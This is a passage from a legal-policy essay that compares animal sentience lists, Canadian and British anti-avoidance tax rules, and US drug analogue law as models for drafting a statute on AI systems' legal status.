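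The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* has a longer list: vertebrates other than humans, cephalopod molluscs such as octopuses and squid, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. The minister may add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve, but the Act sets no test of evidence for adding them. Defra, the environment department, explains in its *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) that the power is for use when the minister considers a type of invertebrate sentient, but the notes are not part of the Act. Neither this power nor the 2006 power lets a minister remove an animal that Parliament listed.

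The 2006 Act restricts how people treat animals. The 2022 Act sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the harm a policy might do to animals as sentient beings. The minister must respond to Parliament within three months, but the Act puts no duty on fishermen or cooks. The law therefore recognises lobsters as sentient in government policy, but the main cruelty law does not cover them. A legislature could give AI systems the same limited recognition at little cost to developers, though this would do little for a system that was suffering.

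The 2022 Act lists the species it covers and gives its standing committee no part in extending the list. The minister can add only invertebrates, which the law defines as animals outside the vertebrate group, so Parliament would have to pass new legislation to include a computer program. Writers on AI sometimes describe the Act as more open than it is. Rost suggests that its framework could in principle extend to non-biological entities. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, he adds that the UK created a standing committee instead of legislating which species qualify.

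### The American list and the laboratory rat

The first regulations under the US Animal Welfare Act, from 1967, covered only dogs, cats, nonhuman primates, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits (quoted in LLRX's legal research guide *Laboratory Animals*, 2005). In 1970 Congress added a general clause. The definition in the U.S. Code names much the same animals, then extends to "such other warm-blooded animal, as the Secretary may determine is being used" for research, testing, exhibition or certain other purposes, or as a pet.

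The Animal Welfare Act's provision for other warm-blooded animals can be read in two ways. Either the Secretary of Agriculture chooses which of these animals deserve protection (strong discretion), or the Secretary only determines which ones people use for the purposes the Act lists (weak discretion). Under the second reading, the Act plainly covers laboratory rats. Yet from 1971 the department's regulations excluded all birds, as well as rats and mice bred for research. Rats, mice and birds make up at least nine-tenths of American laboratory animals.

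In *Animal Welfare; Petition for Rulemaking* (1999), the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which enforces the Act for the department, explained why, without suggesting that rats cannot suffer. It had about 73 inspectors and a budget of about $9.2 million, which had barely changed in seven years. It estimated that including laboratory rats and mice in 1990 would have added 2,324 research sites to the 2,410 facilities it already regulated. Inspecting all the extra research facilities, including those that used birds, would have cost at least $3.5 million a year. APHIS also estimated that at least 90 per cent of these research animals already had other oversight.

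These are reasonable concerns for an inspectorate, but they are about the cost of protection rather than which animals can suffer. The agency left out the animals that laboratories used most. An agency deciding which AI systems to list would face similar pressure, because the most widely used systems would probably cost the most to protect.

Animal welfare groups sued in 1990. A district judge agreed with them in 1992, but an appeals court dismissed the case two years later because the plaintiffs lacked standing. One plaintiff was a scientist who had not worked with rats and mice for several years, so the court thought any future injury to her was too speculative. A plaintiff in a later case had a stronger claim to standing because she was a psychology student who said she regularly saw neglected rats in her college laboratory.

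In *Alternatives Research & Development Foundation v. Glickman* (2000), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the student had standing. It rejected the department's argument that courts could not review the exclusion and preferred the narrower reading, under which the Secretary determines only how people use an animal. The judge found little help in the clause's history, because in 1970 Congress had rejected both a definition covering all warm-blooded animals and one covering any warm-blooded animal "as determined by the Secretary". The judge did not decide whether the exclusion was reasonable.

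The department settled the case and agreed to begin extending its rules to the excluded animals. In May 2002 Congress amended the Act itself to exclude birds and the usual laboratory kinds of rats and mice when they are bred for research. Congress also ordered a study of what including them would involve. The study had to estimate the number of facilities, the costs and the regulatory burden, but it did not have to assess the animals' capacity to suffer.

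Before 2002, the plaintiffs could argue that the agency had misread the Act. After that, the Act deliberately and explicitly excluded the animals, so courts could not include them by interpretation. The exclusion also depends on why the animal was bred, so it applies to a laboratory mouse but not to a pet mouse of the same species. A legislature that wanted to spare its AI laboratories from regulation could similarly exclude "models developed for research", which would give developers a reason to describe their models that way.

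### The eight criteria

In 2020 Defra commissioned a review of whether cephalopods and decapods are sentient. Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who described the gaming problem, led the work. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and looked for eight things:

1. receptors that detect harmful stimuli, called nociceptors;
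2. brain regions that integrate information from different senses;
3. nerve pathways between those receptors and those regions;
4. responses to harm that change with painkillers, anaesthetics or similar drugs, or with the animal's own neurotransmitters;
5. flexible decisions that weigh a threat against a reward;
6. flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound;
7. learning that links harm with something neutral, or finds new ways to avoid it;
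8. signs that an injured animal values painkillers, such as learning to give itself a dose.

Birch and colleagues adapted the list from one that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991, and two of their changes are useful for drafting an equivalence clause. The older list required opioid receptors, which they thought too narrow because other chemicals might regulate pain in an invertebrate. It also required an animal's response to a painful stimulus to be "functionally similar to the human response", which they thought far too vague. A person who touches a hot stove begins to pull away by reflex before feeling the pain, and an animal could have the same reflex and feel nothing. They replaced this criterion with behaviour that a simple reflex could not explain. An AI statute that used the phrase "functionally equivalent" without specifying the function would have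 the same fault as the 1991 wording.

Birch and colleagues rated their confidence, from none to very high, that each group of animals satisfied each criterion. They then counted the criteria on which their confidence was high or very high. They called the evidence of sentience "very strong" if a group had seven or eight of these, "strong" if it had five or six, "substantial" if it had three or four, and "some" if it had two. If it had one or none, they considered sentience unknown, or unlikely if good research had shown that the group did not satisfy the other criteria.

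| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience, by that count |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Astacid lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Some |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |
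| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |

The review's closing discussion puts caridean shrimps in the "substantial" category, although it rates them as meeting only two criteria. The error made no difference because Birch and colleagues recommended protecting all cephalopods and all decapods, even the groups that met one criterion. A low count usually meant that few scientists had studied the animal, and the team was never highly confident that a group failed a criterion. They also thought that a law covering true crabs but not hermit crabs would confuse people and make legal protection depend on which animals scientists happened to study. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, which would meet all eight criteria. British law protects other mammals without requiring a separate study of each, while American law doesn't rely on such evidence and excludes rats.

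Researchers can study crabs without a company's permission, but AI developers control access to their systems. If a regulator treated unstudied systems as unprotected, a developer could keep its system off the list by refusing researchers access. Generalising from studied systems to unstudied ones would reduce the advantage of secrecy, provided the systems were similar.

Birch and colleagues called their count a rule of thumb and did not give the criteria numerical weights because they thought the weights would be partly arbitrary. They regarded the eighth criterion as compelling in its own right, but an animal without feelings could easily meet the first. The invented AI statute's threshold of three capacities out of five would turn a count like this into a legal test. The 2022 Act avoids this by naming only animals and leaving out the criteria. Scientists can therefore improve the criteria,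 as they did between 1991 and 2021, without Parliament having to amend the Act.

Defra published the review on 19 November 2021. On the same day Lord Benyon, a Defra minister, tabled an amendment to add cephalopods and decapods to the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* (2021). The bill became law on 28 April 2022. The change took only five months, but Parliament was already considering a suitable bill, and nobody had to use a power to extend an existing law to more species.

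### Deciding in advance

A published list gives people notice of what the law covers. A fish merchant can look up whether crabs are included instead of guessing how a judge will interpret the science. This is especially important where the penalty is criminal. Deciding in advance also allows time for expert work. Birch and colleagues, a team of five specialists, reviewed a whole literature, whereas a court would mostly depend on the witnesses the two sides chose to call. One decision about decapods also settles the legal status of about 15,000 species, most of which would never come up in a lawsuit.

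This approach delays decisions, and sometimes no decision is made at all. Birch and colleagues advised Defra that decapods and cephalopods already met the test in the Animal Welfare Act 2006. More than four years later, in January 2026, the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* found that the Act still covered only vertebrates and called the differences between British definitions of "animal" scientifically unjustifiable. But the committee explained in a letter to Parliament that this opinion was not a formal report, so the government did not have to respond. In November 2026 a separate advisory body, the Animal Welfare Committee, still listed a review of decapod welfare among its future projects.

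Later that month, Veit's *Breaking News* (2026) announced an open letter in which 126 academics and professionals asked ministers for consistent protection and a clear process for reviewing new evidence. Veit points out that evidence about some insects is growing and that no established process determines when it should lead to a review. The problem also exists outside Britain. Western Australia's animal welfare law covers invertebrates "of a prescribed kind", but the government has prescribed none, according to its *About the Act*.

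Governments sometimes extend protection before the science is settled. In 1993 the UK extended its law on animal experiments to the common octopus, although the chairman of the official advisory committee had written that the evidence did not establish with any certainty that cephalopods feel pain. The UK law did not cover other cephalopods until 2012, after a European directive had covered them, and it still does not cover decapods.

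When several laws each have their own list, the lists can also come to differ. The Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 defines "animals" as including birds and reptiles. The profession's governing body takes this as intentionally leaving out fish, because of what members of Parliament said in 1966. It thinks the Act probably leaves out amphibians too, because the Act does not mention them. On that reading, Parliament excluded fish deliberately but may have overlooked amphibians, and the definition treats both the same way. The Animal Sentience Committee recommends using the 2022 Act's definition in other laws, so that a single amendment would update them all. A legislature with AI protections in several statutes would be wise to define the protected systems once.

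Delay would do more damage with AI than with crabs, whose anatomy does not change while ministers consider the evidence or in response to a list. A company could withdraw an AI system and release a different one before the minister reached a decision. The invented statute could shorten the wait with a deadline. Rost suggests that a law denying AI personhood should go back to the legislature for a compulsory review if a body such as the US National Academies finds a material change in the science. A similar finding could require a minister with the power to extend the list to decide within six months and publish reasons. Drug law also has emergency procedures for adding substances to its schedules.

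A deadline would not prevent refusals, and some refusals are legitimate because protecting a kind of system has drawbacks that elected politicians should weigh. Congress at least made its choice openly in 2002, after an agency had excluded the same animals by regulation for three decades. A tribunal empowered to apply the catch-all itself could protect an individual system while ministers delayed, but developers would then lose some of the advance notice that makes a list attractive.

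### What would count as a kind of AI system

The 2006 Act refers to "animals of the kind concerned" but does not specify how broad a kind should be. Birch and colleagues considered "decapod crustacean" about right. Swiss law uses a narrower group, decapods that mainly walk. This excludes caridean shrimps, which swim, although the evidence of sentience is as strong for them as for spiny lobsters. Biological groups work fairly well as legal categories because related animals have inherited much of their anatomy from common ancestors, so evidence about one species is some evidence about its relatives. AI has no such classification system, and all the possible units have drawbacks.

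The most precise unit to list is a model version, meaning a trained program exactly as its developer released it. Test results would then apply to exactly what experts had tested. But each update would count as a new, unlisted kind, so a developer could escape a listing by releasing an update. Birch and colleagues rejected species-by-species grading partly because it would leave most decapods in the "unknown" category, and grading AI systems by version would leave most versions there too.

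A listing by architecture, the general design of a model, is much harder to escape. Most large language models are transformers, so listing transformers would cover their successors too. It would also cover small programs that translate menus or sort email. Two models with the same architecture can be trained quite differently, so evidence about one may reveal little about whether the other has pain-like states.

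A lineage might be a closer match for a biological group. It consists of a model and every model that developers make by training it further. Each descendant starts with its parent's weights, the numbers set during training, so evidence about the parent would usually bear on the descendant. Further training can add or remove abilities, however. The main weakness is that a company with enough money could start a new lineage by training a model from scratch.

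The fourth possibility is the deployed system, which is the model plus the memory, tools and instructions that a product adds to it. This suits the invented statute best in one respect, because a capacity such as lasting memory may belong to the product and not to the model. But no minister could list every deployed system, because one model can run in thousands of products and customers can change their settings in an afternoon.

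Whether the minister lists a model lineage or a deployed system would affect which of the four systems in the invented example are protected. Suppose that Systems A, B and C all run on the same model. If the minister lists that model's lineage, System B stays protected even though its developer has moved the pain-like states to an outside service. But the listing also protects System C, the near miss with only two capacities. If the minister instead lists System A as a deployed system, System C is not protected, but neither is System B, because its developer has avoided the law by moving one component.

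A reasonable compromise would be to list lineages and let a developer apply to exempt a particular product by proving that it lacks the required capacities. Requiring the developer to produce the evidence is fair because the developer controls access to the system. Tribunals would examine individual products only when a developer applied, and the product would stay protected until the tribunal decided.

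The statute would also have to specify when protection begins. The 2006 Act excludes foetuses and embryos. The law on experiments protects mammals, birds and reptiles from two-thirds of the way through gestation or incubation, and fish and amphibians once they can feed independently. An AI model may go through months of training before release. If feedback during training can cause pain-like states, a law that protected only released systems would protect them too late.

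## Tax law: a general rule behind the specific ones

Tax law is better evidence than lists of protected animals of what happens to a precise rule when well-advised people want to escape it, because companies rearrange their affairs around tax statutes but nobody can redesign a crab to keep it off a list. Many legislatures have responded by keeping both specific anti-avoidance rules, which each block one described kind of avoidance, and a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which covers schemes that get past the specific ones. Canada has had both since 1988.

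### Why tax systems keep both kinds of rule

Canada taxes companies year by year, but a company that loses money may deduct the loss from its profits in other years. Otherwise a business with good and bad years would pay more tax than a steady one with the same total profit. This causes trouble when a failed company has large losses and no profits to deduct them from, because profitable companies would pay for the deduction.

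According to the history in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), Parliament added a specific rule to stop people from buying companies for their losses when it widened the deduction in 1958. A company could not use an old loss if it had given up the business that made the loss and more than half of its shares belonged to people who had owned none at the end of the year of the loss. By 1960 a tax writer had pointed out that a buyer could avoid the rule by acquiring a single share before that year ended. In 1963 Parliament changed the test to whether someone had acquired control of the company. It later extended the rule to people who tried to avoid it by acquiring only a right to buy controlling shares.

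Each repair made the Act longer, gave tax planners new wording to work around, and did not apply to completed deals. Corporate tax revenue for 1985–86 fell $1.2 billion short of the first forecasts, which contemporaries blamed largely on the unexpected use of old losses. Parliament enacted the GAAR in 1988 to break the cycle, and repealed some specific rules it thought were no longer necessary.

It kept many others because a clear test is useful even if a few people get round it. Most people who buy a company do not do so for tax reasons, and they need to know in advance how the purchase will affect its losses. The GAAR is a last resort for the small number of deals, usually planned by professionals, that get round a clear test. In a combined AI statute, the trigger list would likewise settle ordinary cases with little effort, and the catch-all would mean that the legislature did not have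 to amend the list whenever a developer found a way round it.

### Canada's three-step test

A Canadian court applying the GAAR takes three steps:

1. It decides whether there was a tax benefit, which can be a delay in paying tax as well as a reduction.
2. It decides whether there was an avoidance transaction. Until 2024 this meant a transaction whose primary purpose was to obtain the tax benefit.
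3. It decides whether the transaction was abusive. To do this, it works out the rationale of the provisions that the taxpayer relied on or avoided, and then considers whether the result of the transaction frustrates that rationale.

The taxpayer has to disprove the benefit or prove a genuine non-tax purpose, while the government has to prove clear abuse. Most of the argument is about this third step. By then the court has accepted that the taxpayer obeyed every specific provision, because otherwise the government could have enforced the provision the taxpayer broke.

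Canadian courts also still accept the principle, from the British Duke of Westminster case of 1936, that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. The government must tie the abuse to the rationale of particular provisions, and a judge may not apply the GAAR to a scheme merely because it is clever or immoral, or offends some general idea of what tax law should do. The GAAR is therefore a free-standing but confined standard. The judge starts from the reason for an existing provision, rather than looking for a trait that several listed items share, as with an open list.

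### How Deans Knight avoided a change of control

The company in *Deans Knight* began as Forbes Medi-Tech, which researched drugs and sold food additives. By the end of 2007 it had about $90 million (Canadian) in unused losses, research expenses and tax credits, but only enough cash for a few months. It was unlikely to ever earn enough to use these deductions itself. Its chief financial officer had told the board that a buyer might pay 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar for them, or up to $4 million.

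The specific rule stood in the way. Canadian courts interpret "control" in that rule as legal control, which generally means owning enough shares to elect a majority of the board. If an investor acquired legal control and changed the business, the company would lose its deductions. In 2008 the company and an investor, Matco Capital, made an agreement that avoided this:

- The company became the subsidiary of a new parent and transferred its assets and debts to that parent. This left a shell with little except its tax deductions.
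- Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture, a type of loan, which it could convert into 35 per cent of the shell's voting shares and all its non-voting shares. That came to 79 per cent of the equity but a minority of the votes.
- Matco guaranteed the parent at least $800,000 for its remaining shares, whether or not the parent sold them.
- Matco had a year to find the shell a new business. In the meantime the shell could do nothing except consider Matco's proposal, and it needed Matco's consent to issue shares, pay dividends or sign contracts.

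The parent could refuse the proposal, but it would then lose the guaranteed payment.

The parties took great care to avoid a change in legal control. If every shareholder had signed the agreement, it might have counted as a unanimous shareholder agreement, which can confer legal control. Matco's managing director therefore bought 100 shares through a separate company that did not sign. The agreement also required the parent to buy back the debenture and pay Matco a further $1 million if control changed.

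Matco found a mutual fund manager, Deans Knight Capital Management, that wanted to buy high-yield corporate debt while the financial crisis was keeping prices low. In March 2009 the shell, renamed after the fund manager, raised more than $100 million from the public for this purpose. It then used nearly $65 million of the old drug company's deductions to reduce its tax for 2009 to 2012. The tax authority challenged the deductions, a risk disclosed to investors in the prospectus.

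The Tax Court found the transactions were not abusive. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed, and in May 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the Court of Appeal's decision by seven votes to one. By then everyone accepted that Matco had never acquired legal control and that the first two steps of the GAAR test were satisfied.

### The rationale and the means

Justice Rowe, writing for the majority, distinguished a provision's rationale from the means Parliament chose to serve it. The rationale of the loss rule was to stop unrelated people from acquiring a company to deduct its losses from the income of another business, for the benefit of new shareholders. Legal control was only the means, though Parliament had good reason to choose it, because it is easy to check and gives roughly the right answer in most cases. The main alternative, control in fact, would have been too broad, since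 it could have covered, for example, a lender whose rescue loan left a struggling company dependent on it.

Rowe criticised both lower courts for replacing one legal test with another. The Tax Court had considered whether Matco had "effective control", and the appeal court whether it had "actual control". Neither phrase explains why Parliament cared who controlled a company. For Rowe, a rationale is a short description of an aim, and the court compares that aim with the result of a transaction. Legal control would remain the test under the specific rule, and a deal that stopped short of legal control would not automatically be abusive.

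The company had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only the tax deductions connected it with its past. Matco had arranged who the directors would be and could veto most of what they did. The parent still formally held a majority of the votes, but it could hardly use its rights as a shareholder without Matco's consent. Rowe therefore concluded that Matco had achieved the "functional equivalent" of acquiring control, meaning that it had brought about the result the loss rule was meant to prevent without directly obtaining the shareholder rights that trigger the rule.

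Anyone borrowing that phrase for an AI statute should look closely at the definition. Rowe compared Matco's powers with those of a majority shareholder, much as a court would under an equivalence clause, but he judged equivalence by the outcome, in light of the provision's rationale. System B in the invented statute, whose pain-like states run on a separate service, is structured like the Matco deal. A court following Rowe would consider whether the arrangement still produces what the legislature wanted to regulate. It probably does if the pain-like states still redirect B's behaviour as before.

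### Justice Côté and the deliberate gap

Justice Côté, the lone dissenter, agreed that the GAAR can supplement a specific rule. But she objected that Parliament often means exactly what it enacts, and that the test it chose is then part of the rule's rationale. In 1988 Parliament had defined control in fact and used it in some tax provisions, but had kept legal control in this one. She concluded that Parliament had knowingly chosen legal control, and that the courts could not undo the choice by treating that test as merely a means to the rule's purpose.

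Côté also distinguished deliberate gaps from accidental ones. If Parliament did not or could not foresee a strategy, the gap that allows it is probably accidental, and a court may use the GAAR to fill it. If Parliament drafts a specific rule that leaves a highly foreseeable gap, the gap is probably deliberate, and using it should not count as abuse. She took this distinction from *Alta Energy*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court let a Luxembourg company use a tax treaty exemption although it had little economic connection with Luxembourg. Canada had known that investors used Luxembourg companies in this way, and had wanted the investment more than the tax. Gaining influence over a company by contract, without buying a majority of its shares, is not an unusual strategy either.

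The majority accepted that what Parliament knew is relevant, but refused to limit the GAAR to strategies that nobody had foreseen. It found no sign that Parliament had decided to tolerate the trade in losses, since Parliament had repeatedly tightened the restrictions. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the amendment on rights to buy controlling shares. Rowe thought it proved that legal control was only a rough proxy, because Parliament had been willing to look beyond it. Côté thought it showed that Parliament had considered contractual rights and had covered only those that led to shares.

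She also objected that functional equivalence was a new concept with "no known boundaries", and that an ordinary contract could never be equivalent to a company's constitution because the law enforces them so differently. She pointed out that Rowe's rationale still referred to companies being "acquired", which she considered another word for control. That is a fair point, since it is hard to explain what Parliament disliked without some idea of taking over a company. But taking over a company need not mean buying most of its voting shares, and so little of the old company survived this deal that the majority seems right on the facts.

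The argument from foreseeability is harder to dismiss in general, because legislators sometimes hear about a loophole and choose to leave it open. In AI status law, it would support excluding System C, the near miss, because a legislature that requires three capacities out of five knows that some systems will have two. It could also help the developer of System B, which would be a bad result. Moving a capacity to another company's servers is an obvious way around a trigger list, so a statute that did not address this would leave a highly foreseeable gap. The drafters could avoid the problem by stating that the list is not meant to exclude systems that spread their capacities across several services.

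### DAC Investment Holdings

DAC Investment Holdings left a status category in a much simpler way. Canada imposes an extra tax on the investment income of Canadian-controlled private corporations, refundable when they pay dividends, to stop people from delaying personal tax by holding investments through a company. DAC, an Ontario company in this category, planned to sell shares that had risen in value. Shortly before the sale, it moved its place of incorporation to the British Virgin Islands through a procedure called continuance. It remained resident in Canada for tax purposes, but the law now treated it as incorporated abroad, so it was no longer a Canadian-controlled private corporation and paid a lower rate on the gain.

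According to Canadian Lawyer's case summary, *His Majesty the King v. DAC Investment Holdings Inc*, both sides accepted that there was a tax benefit and an avoidance transaction, so the only question left was abuse. In May 2024 the Tax Court found no abuse, reasoning that Parliament had deliberately created different tax regimes for different types of company and that DAC had simply moved from one to another. On 20 February 2026, three Federal Court of Appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision in *His Majesty the King v. DAC Investment Holdings Inc*. Justice Woods wrote the judgment, as she had the appeal court's judgment in *Deans Knight*.

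A law firm's commentary, Aird & Berlis' *Federal Court of Appeal Applies GAAR to CCPC Planning*, explains where the two courts disagreed. The appeal court thought the Tax Court had described the purpose of the provisions too generally, in terms of a coherent system of corporate tax, when their actual aim was to prevent people from deferring tax. The continuance was a formal step that changed nothing about DAC's economic or commercial position. If it worked, the rules against deferral would in effect be optional.

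Both courts drew on the same legislative history and policy background, but the Tax Court saw a line that Parliament had drawn, while the appeal court saw a taxpayer exploiting it. Aird & Berlis conclude that the GAAR does little to constrain judges at the abuse stage, because the result can depend on how they word the purpose. Blakes' *The First Five FCA Tax Decisions of 2026* (2026) also treats the case as a sign of uncertainty and contrasts the appeal court's ruling with the Tax Court's 57-page analysis.

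Law firms that advise taxpayers have some interest in stressing uncertainty, but the two cases support their view. In *Deans Knight*, the company lost because it described the purpose too narrowly, as nothing more than the legal test. In the later case, the Tax Court erred by describing the purpose too broadly. Judges have no formula for deciding how broadly to describe a purpose.

DAC Investment Holdings applied for leave to appeal on 21 April 2026, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *DAC Investment Holdings Inc. v. His Majesty the King* (2026). Parliament had already closed this route for later transactions, in 2022 according to Counter Tax's *Non-CCPC Planning and GAAR Boundaries*. The amendment does not show who was right about the earlier law, because Parliament might have made it because the manoeuvre was abusive, or because it thought the manoeuvre was legal and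 wanted to change that. In *Deans Knight*, the majority declined to consider a provision that Parliament enacted after the transactions.

AI developers could try similar manoeuvres. A company might transfer a model to a foreign subsidiary, or relabel a product as a research prototype, and then argue that the system was no longer in the protected category. Under the appeal court's reasoning, the system would keep its protection if only the paperwork had changed. Under the Tax Court's reasoning, the developer could reply that the legislature had drawn the categories and could redraw them.

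### The government's record and the 2024 amendments

By March 2024 the government had won about half of the GAAR cases that the courts had decided, so a company planning an aggressive transaction cannot be sure of the outcome. The split is probably this even partly because clear cases tend to settle or never arise, which leaves mostly cases that each side thought it could win. The government's win in *Deans Knight* did not guarantee later victories. In November 2025, according to Mondaq's *Case Comment*, the Federal Court of Appeal rejected a GAAR challenge to transactions by which the media company Quebecor used losses.

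Parliament strengthened the GAAR in 2024. The second step now covers a transaction if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes, even if not the primary one. A new provision also directs courts to consider economic substance. Signs that a transaction lacks it include little change in the taxpayer's prospects of profit and loss, and an expected tax saving that exceeds the expected return from everything else. A significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse but does not prove it.

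The amendments also added a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax benefit, which a taxpayer can avoid by disclosing the transaction to the tax authority. Before that, the GAAR itself did little to deter companies from avoiding tax, because a company that lost would forfeit at most the benefit it had hoped to gain, plus interest and legal fees. In the DAC case, the appeal court confirmed that GAAR adjustments may go no further than denying the benefit. An AI catch-all with no penalty would have the same weakness, since a developer who lost would only have to start obeying the law.

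The idea of economic substance would adapt quite well to AI. A tribunal could compare a product before and after its developer changed it. If the new version did the same things for users at about the same speed and cost, and the main difference was its legal status, the change probably lacked substance. Engineers can run that comparison without a theory of consciousness. It would help catch System B, whose users might notice no difference, but it would be useless for a system that its developer had built in an unusual way from the beginning, because there would be no earlier version to compare.

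### The United Kingdom's rule

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, gives taxpayers more benefit of the doubt. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, has to show that entering into or carrying out the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even a judge who thinks a scheme was unreasonable must find for the taxpayer if someone else could reasonably take the opposite view. Relevant circumstances include whether the results fit the principles and policy of the tax provisions, and whether the taxpayer used contrived or abnormal steps.

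Both Canadian companies might well have won under the British test because of its second "reasonable". A Tax Court judge found DAC's move acceptable after long analysis, and both a Tax Court judge and a Supreme Court justice sided with Deans Knight. Such a split among judges is some evidence, though not proof, that reasonable people could hold either view.

Before the UK tax authority uses the rule, it generally has to refer the arrangement to an outside advisory panel. Three members give an opinion on whether entering into and carrying out the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. The opinion is not binding, but a court or tribunal must take it into account, along with official guidance that the panel has approved. The panel publishes its opinions without naming the taxpayers, so advisers can learn its reasoning even in cases that never reach court.

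The Act also has a priority clause. Some tax provisions are written to apply to the exclusion of anything else, and a taxpayer might argue that they exclude the general rule too. The clause prevents this by making all such provisions subject to the general rule. But it would not have settled the dispute between Rowe and Côté, because a judge can accept that the general rule prevails over a specific one and still conclude that Parliament left a gap on purpose, so that using the gap was not abusive.

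### What would carry over to AI status

The distinction between rationale and means would be useful in AI law. If a statute listed lasting memory because it helps show that a system has continuing interests, a tribunal that knew that reason could see that moving the memory to users' phones makes little difference.

Canadian judges can usually find the rationale for a tax rule in historical records. In *Deans Knight*, the majority quoted a 1958 Senate debate, the finance minister's 1963 speeches and a 1966 royal commission report, all of which treated the sale of losses as something to prevent. A new AI statute would have no such history, but the legislature could instead explain in the text or in official notes why each capacity is on the list. It would also help to specify how broad the purpose is, because the courts in the DAC case disagreed about that.

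Even if an AI statute stated its purpose clearly, a tribunal applying it would face a difficulty that tax judges do not. Once Rowe had identified the rationale of the loss rule, he could read a contract and see whether Matco had got what Parliament wanted to deny it. If the AI statute's purpose is to prevent suffering, the tribunal has to decide whether System B can suffer, and it cannot tell that by examining B's software.

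Scientists could also undermine the reason for listing a capacity, whereas no experiment could refute Parliament's reason for restricting the sale of tax losses. A legislature might list the broadcasting of information because global workspace theory connects it with consciousness. If researchers later abandoned the theory, broadcasting would still be on the list, but the tribunal would no longer have a good reason to protect systems that did something equivalent.

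AI status law would need a different standard of proof from tax law. In Canada, abuse must be clear, and the taxpayer gets the benefit of any doubt. The British test goes further and protects a taxpayer whose conduct someone could reasonably defend. Specialists reasonably disagree about whether any machine can be sentient, so a catch-all with either standard would protect hardly any AI systems if the tribunal had to decide about sentience directly. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because a company that wrongly escapes tax can pay it later with interest, but nobody can undo what a system suffered while its case was in the courts.

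The legislature could avoid this problem by stating its rationale in terms that a tribunal can check. It could declare that it wants to protect systems in which pain-like states redirect behaviour across different tasks, wherever those states are hosted. A tribunal could apply that to System B without deciding whether B feels anything. But the rationale would then be nearly the same as the test, and a lawyer could use Côté's argument that the legislature meant to go no further.

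An advisory panel would be easier to borrow than the rest of the British rule. Its members could include engineers and consciousness researchers, and its published opinions would give developers some guidance before they released a product. The panel could report how far specialists agreed about a particular design, though it could not resolve the scientific disagreement.

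## Drug law: schedules, analogue clauses and fair warning

American drug law, like the invented AI statute, pairs a list with an equivalence clause, which covers substances "substantially similar" to the controlled drugs on the list. A chemist can alter a molecule to escape the list, as a developer could alter a program. Someone who misjudges the drug clause can go to prison, whereas a taxpayer who misjudges a general anti-avoidance rule usually loses money. American courts have therefore had to decide how much warning the government owes people before it uses a catch-all against them.

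### How drugs get onto the schedules

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists called schedules. Schedule I has the tightest controls and is for drugs such as heroin and LSD, which have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, is in Schedule II because doctors use it for severe pain. Congress can add a drug by passing a law, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add one by regulation, in consultation with the health department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), the DEA has to consider eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology, history of abuse and risk of dependence.

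Gathering that evidence takes time, and an entry that names one molecule covers little else. By adding or moving a few atoms, a chemist may produce a substance that has the same effect but is not on any schedule. In 1985 a Senate committee reported that this left the police one step behind underground chemists. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that officials still compared keeping up with new substances to a game of "whack-a-mole".

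### The Federal Analogue Act

Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, usually called the Federal Analogue Act. Under its definition in the U.S. Code, a "controlled substance analogue" is a substance:

1. whose chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II;
2. whose stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect on the central nervous system is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug; or
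3. which a particular person represents or intends to have such an effect.

If an analogue is intended for human consumption, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug. This can make the catch-all harsher than the list, because an unlisted analogue of a Schedule II drug such as fentanyl comes under the stricter rules of Schedule I. Drafters of an AI statute would likewise have to decide whether a system that qualifies under the catch-all gets the same protection as one that meets the trigger list.

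Sellers of new drugs soon tried to exploit the condition about human consumption. Stephen McFadden, who supplied "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, often labelled them "not for human consumption", though he also compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. Some were also labelled as containing none of certain controlled drugs or their analogues, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in his case (on FindLaw). In 2018 Congress added a list of evidence that courts may consider, including the marketing, the price, and whether the substance works for its claimed use (PolicyRisk, *Title 21, §813*, 2026). A label alone no longer proves that a product is not meant for human consumption. An AI statute could treat labels such as "research prototype" the same way.

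### The missing "and"

In *United States v. Forbes*, Babcock (1992), a federal judge in Colorado, ruled that an analogue must have a similar structure and must also either have a similar effect or be claimed or intended to have one. The word "or" before the third clause suggests that any one of the three is enough, but Babcock explained that this reading would make concentrated caffeine or alcohol an analogue because of its effect alone, and powdered sugar an analogue whenever somebody passed it off as cocaine.

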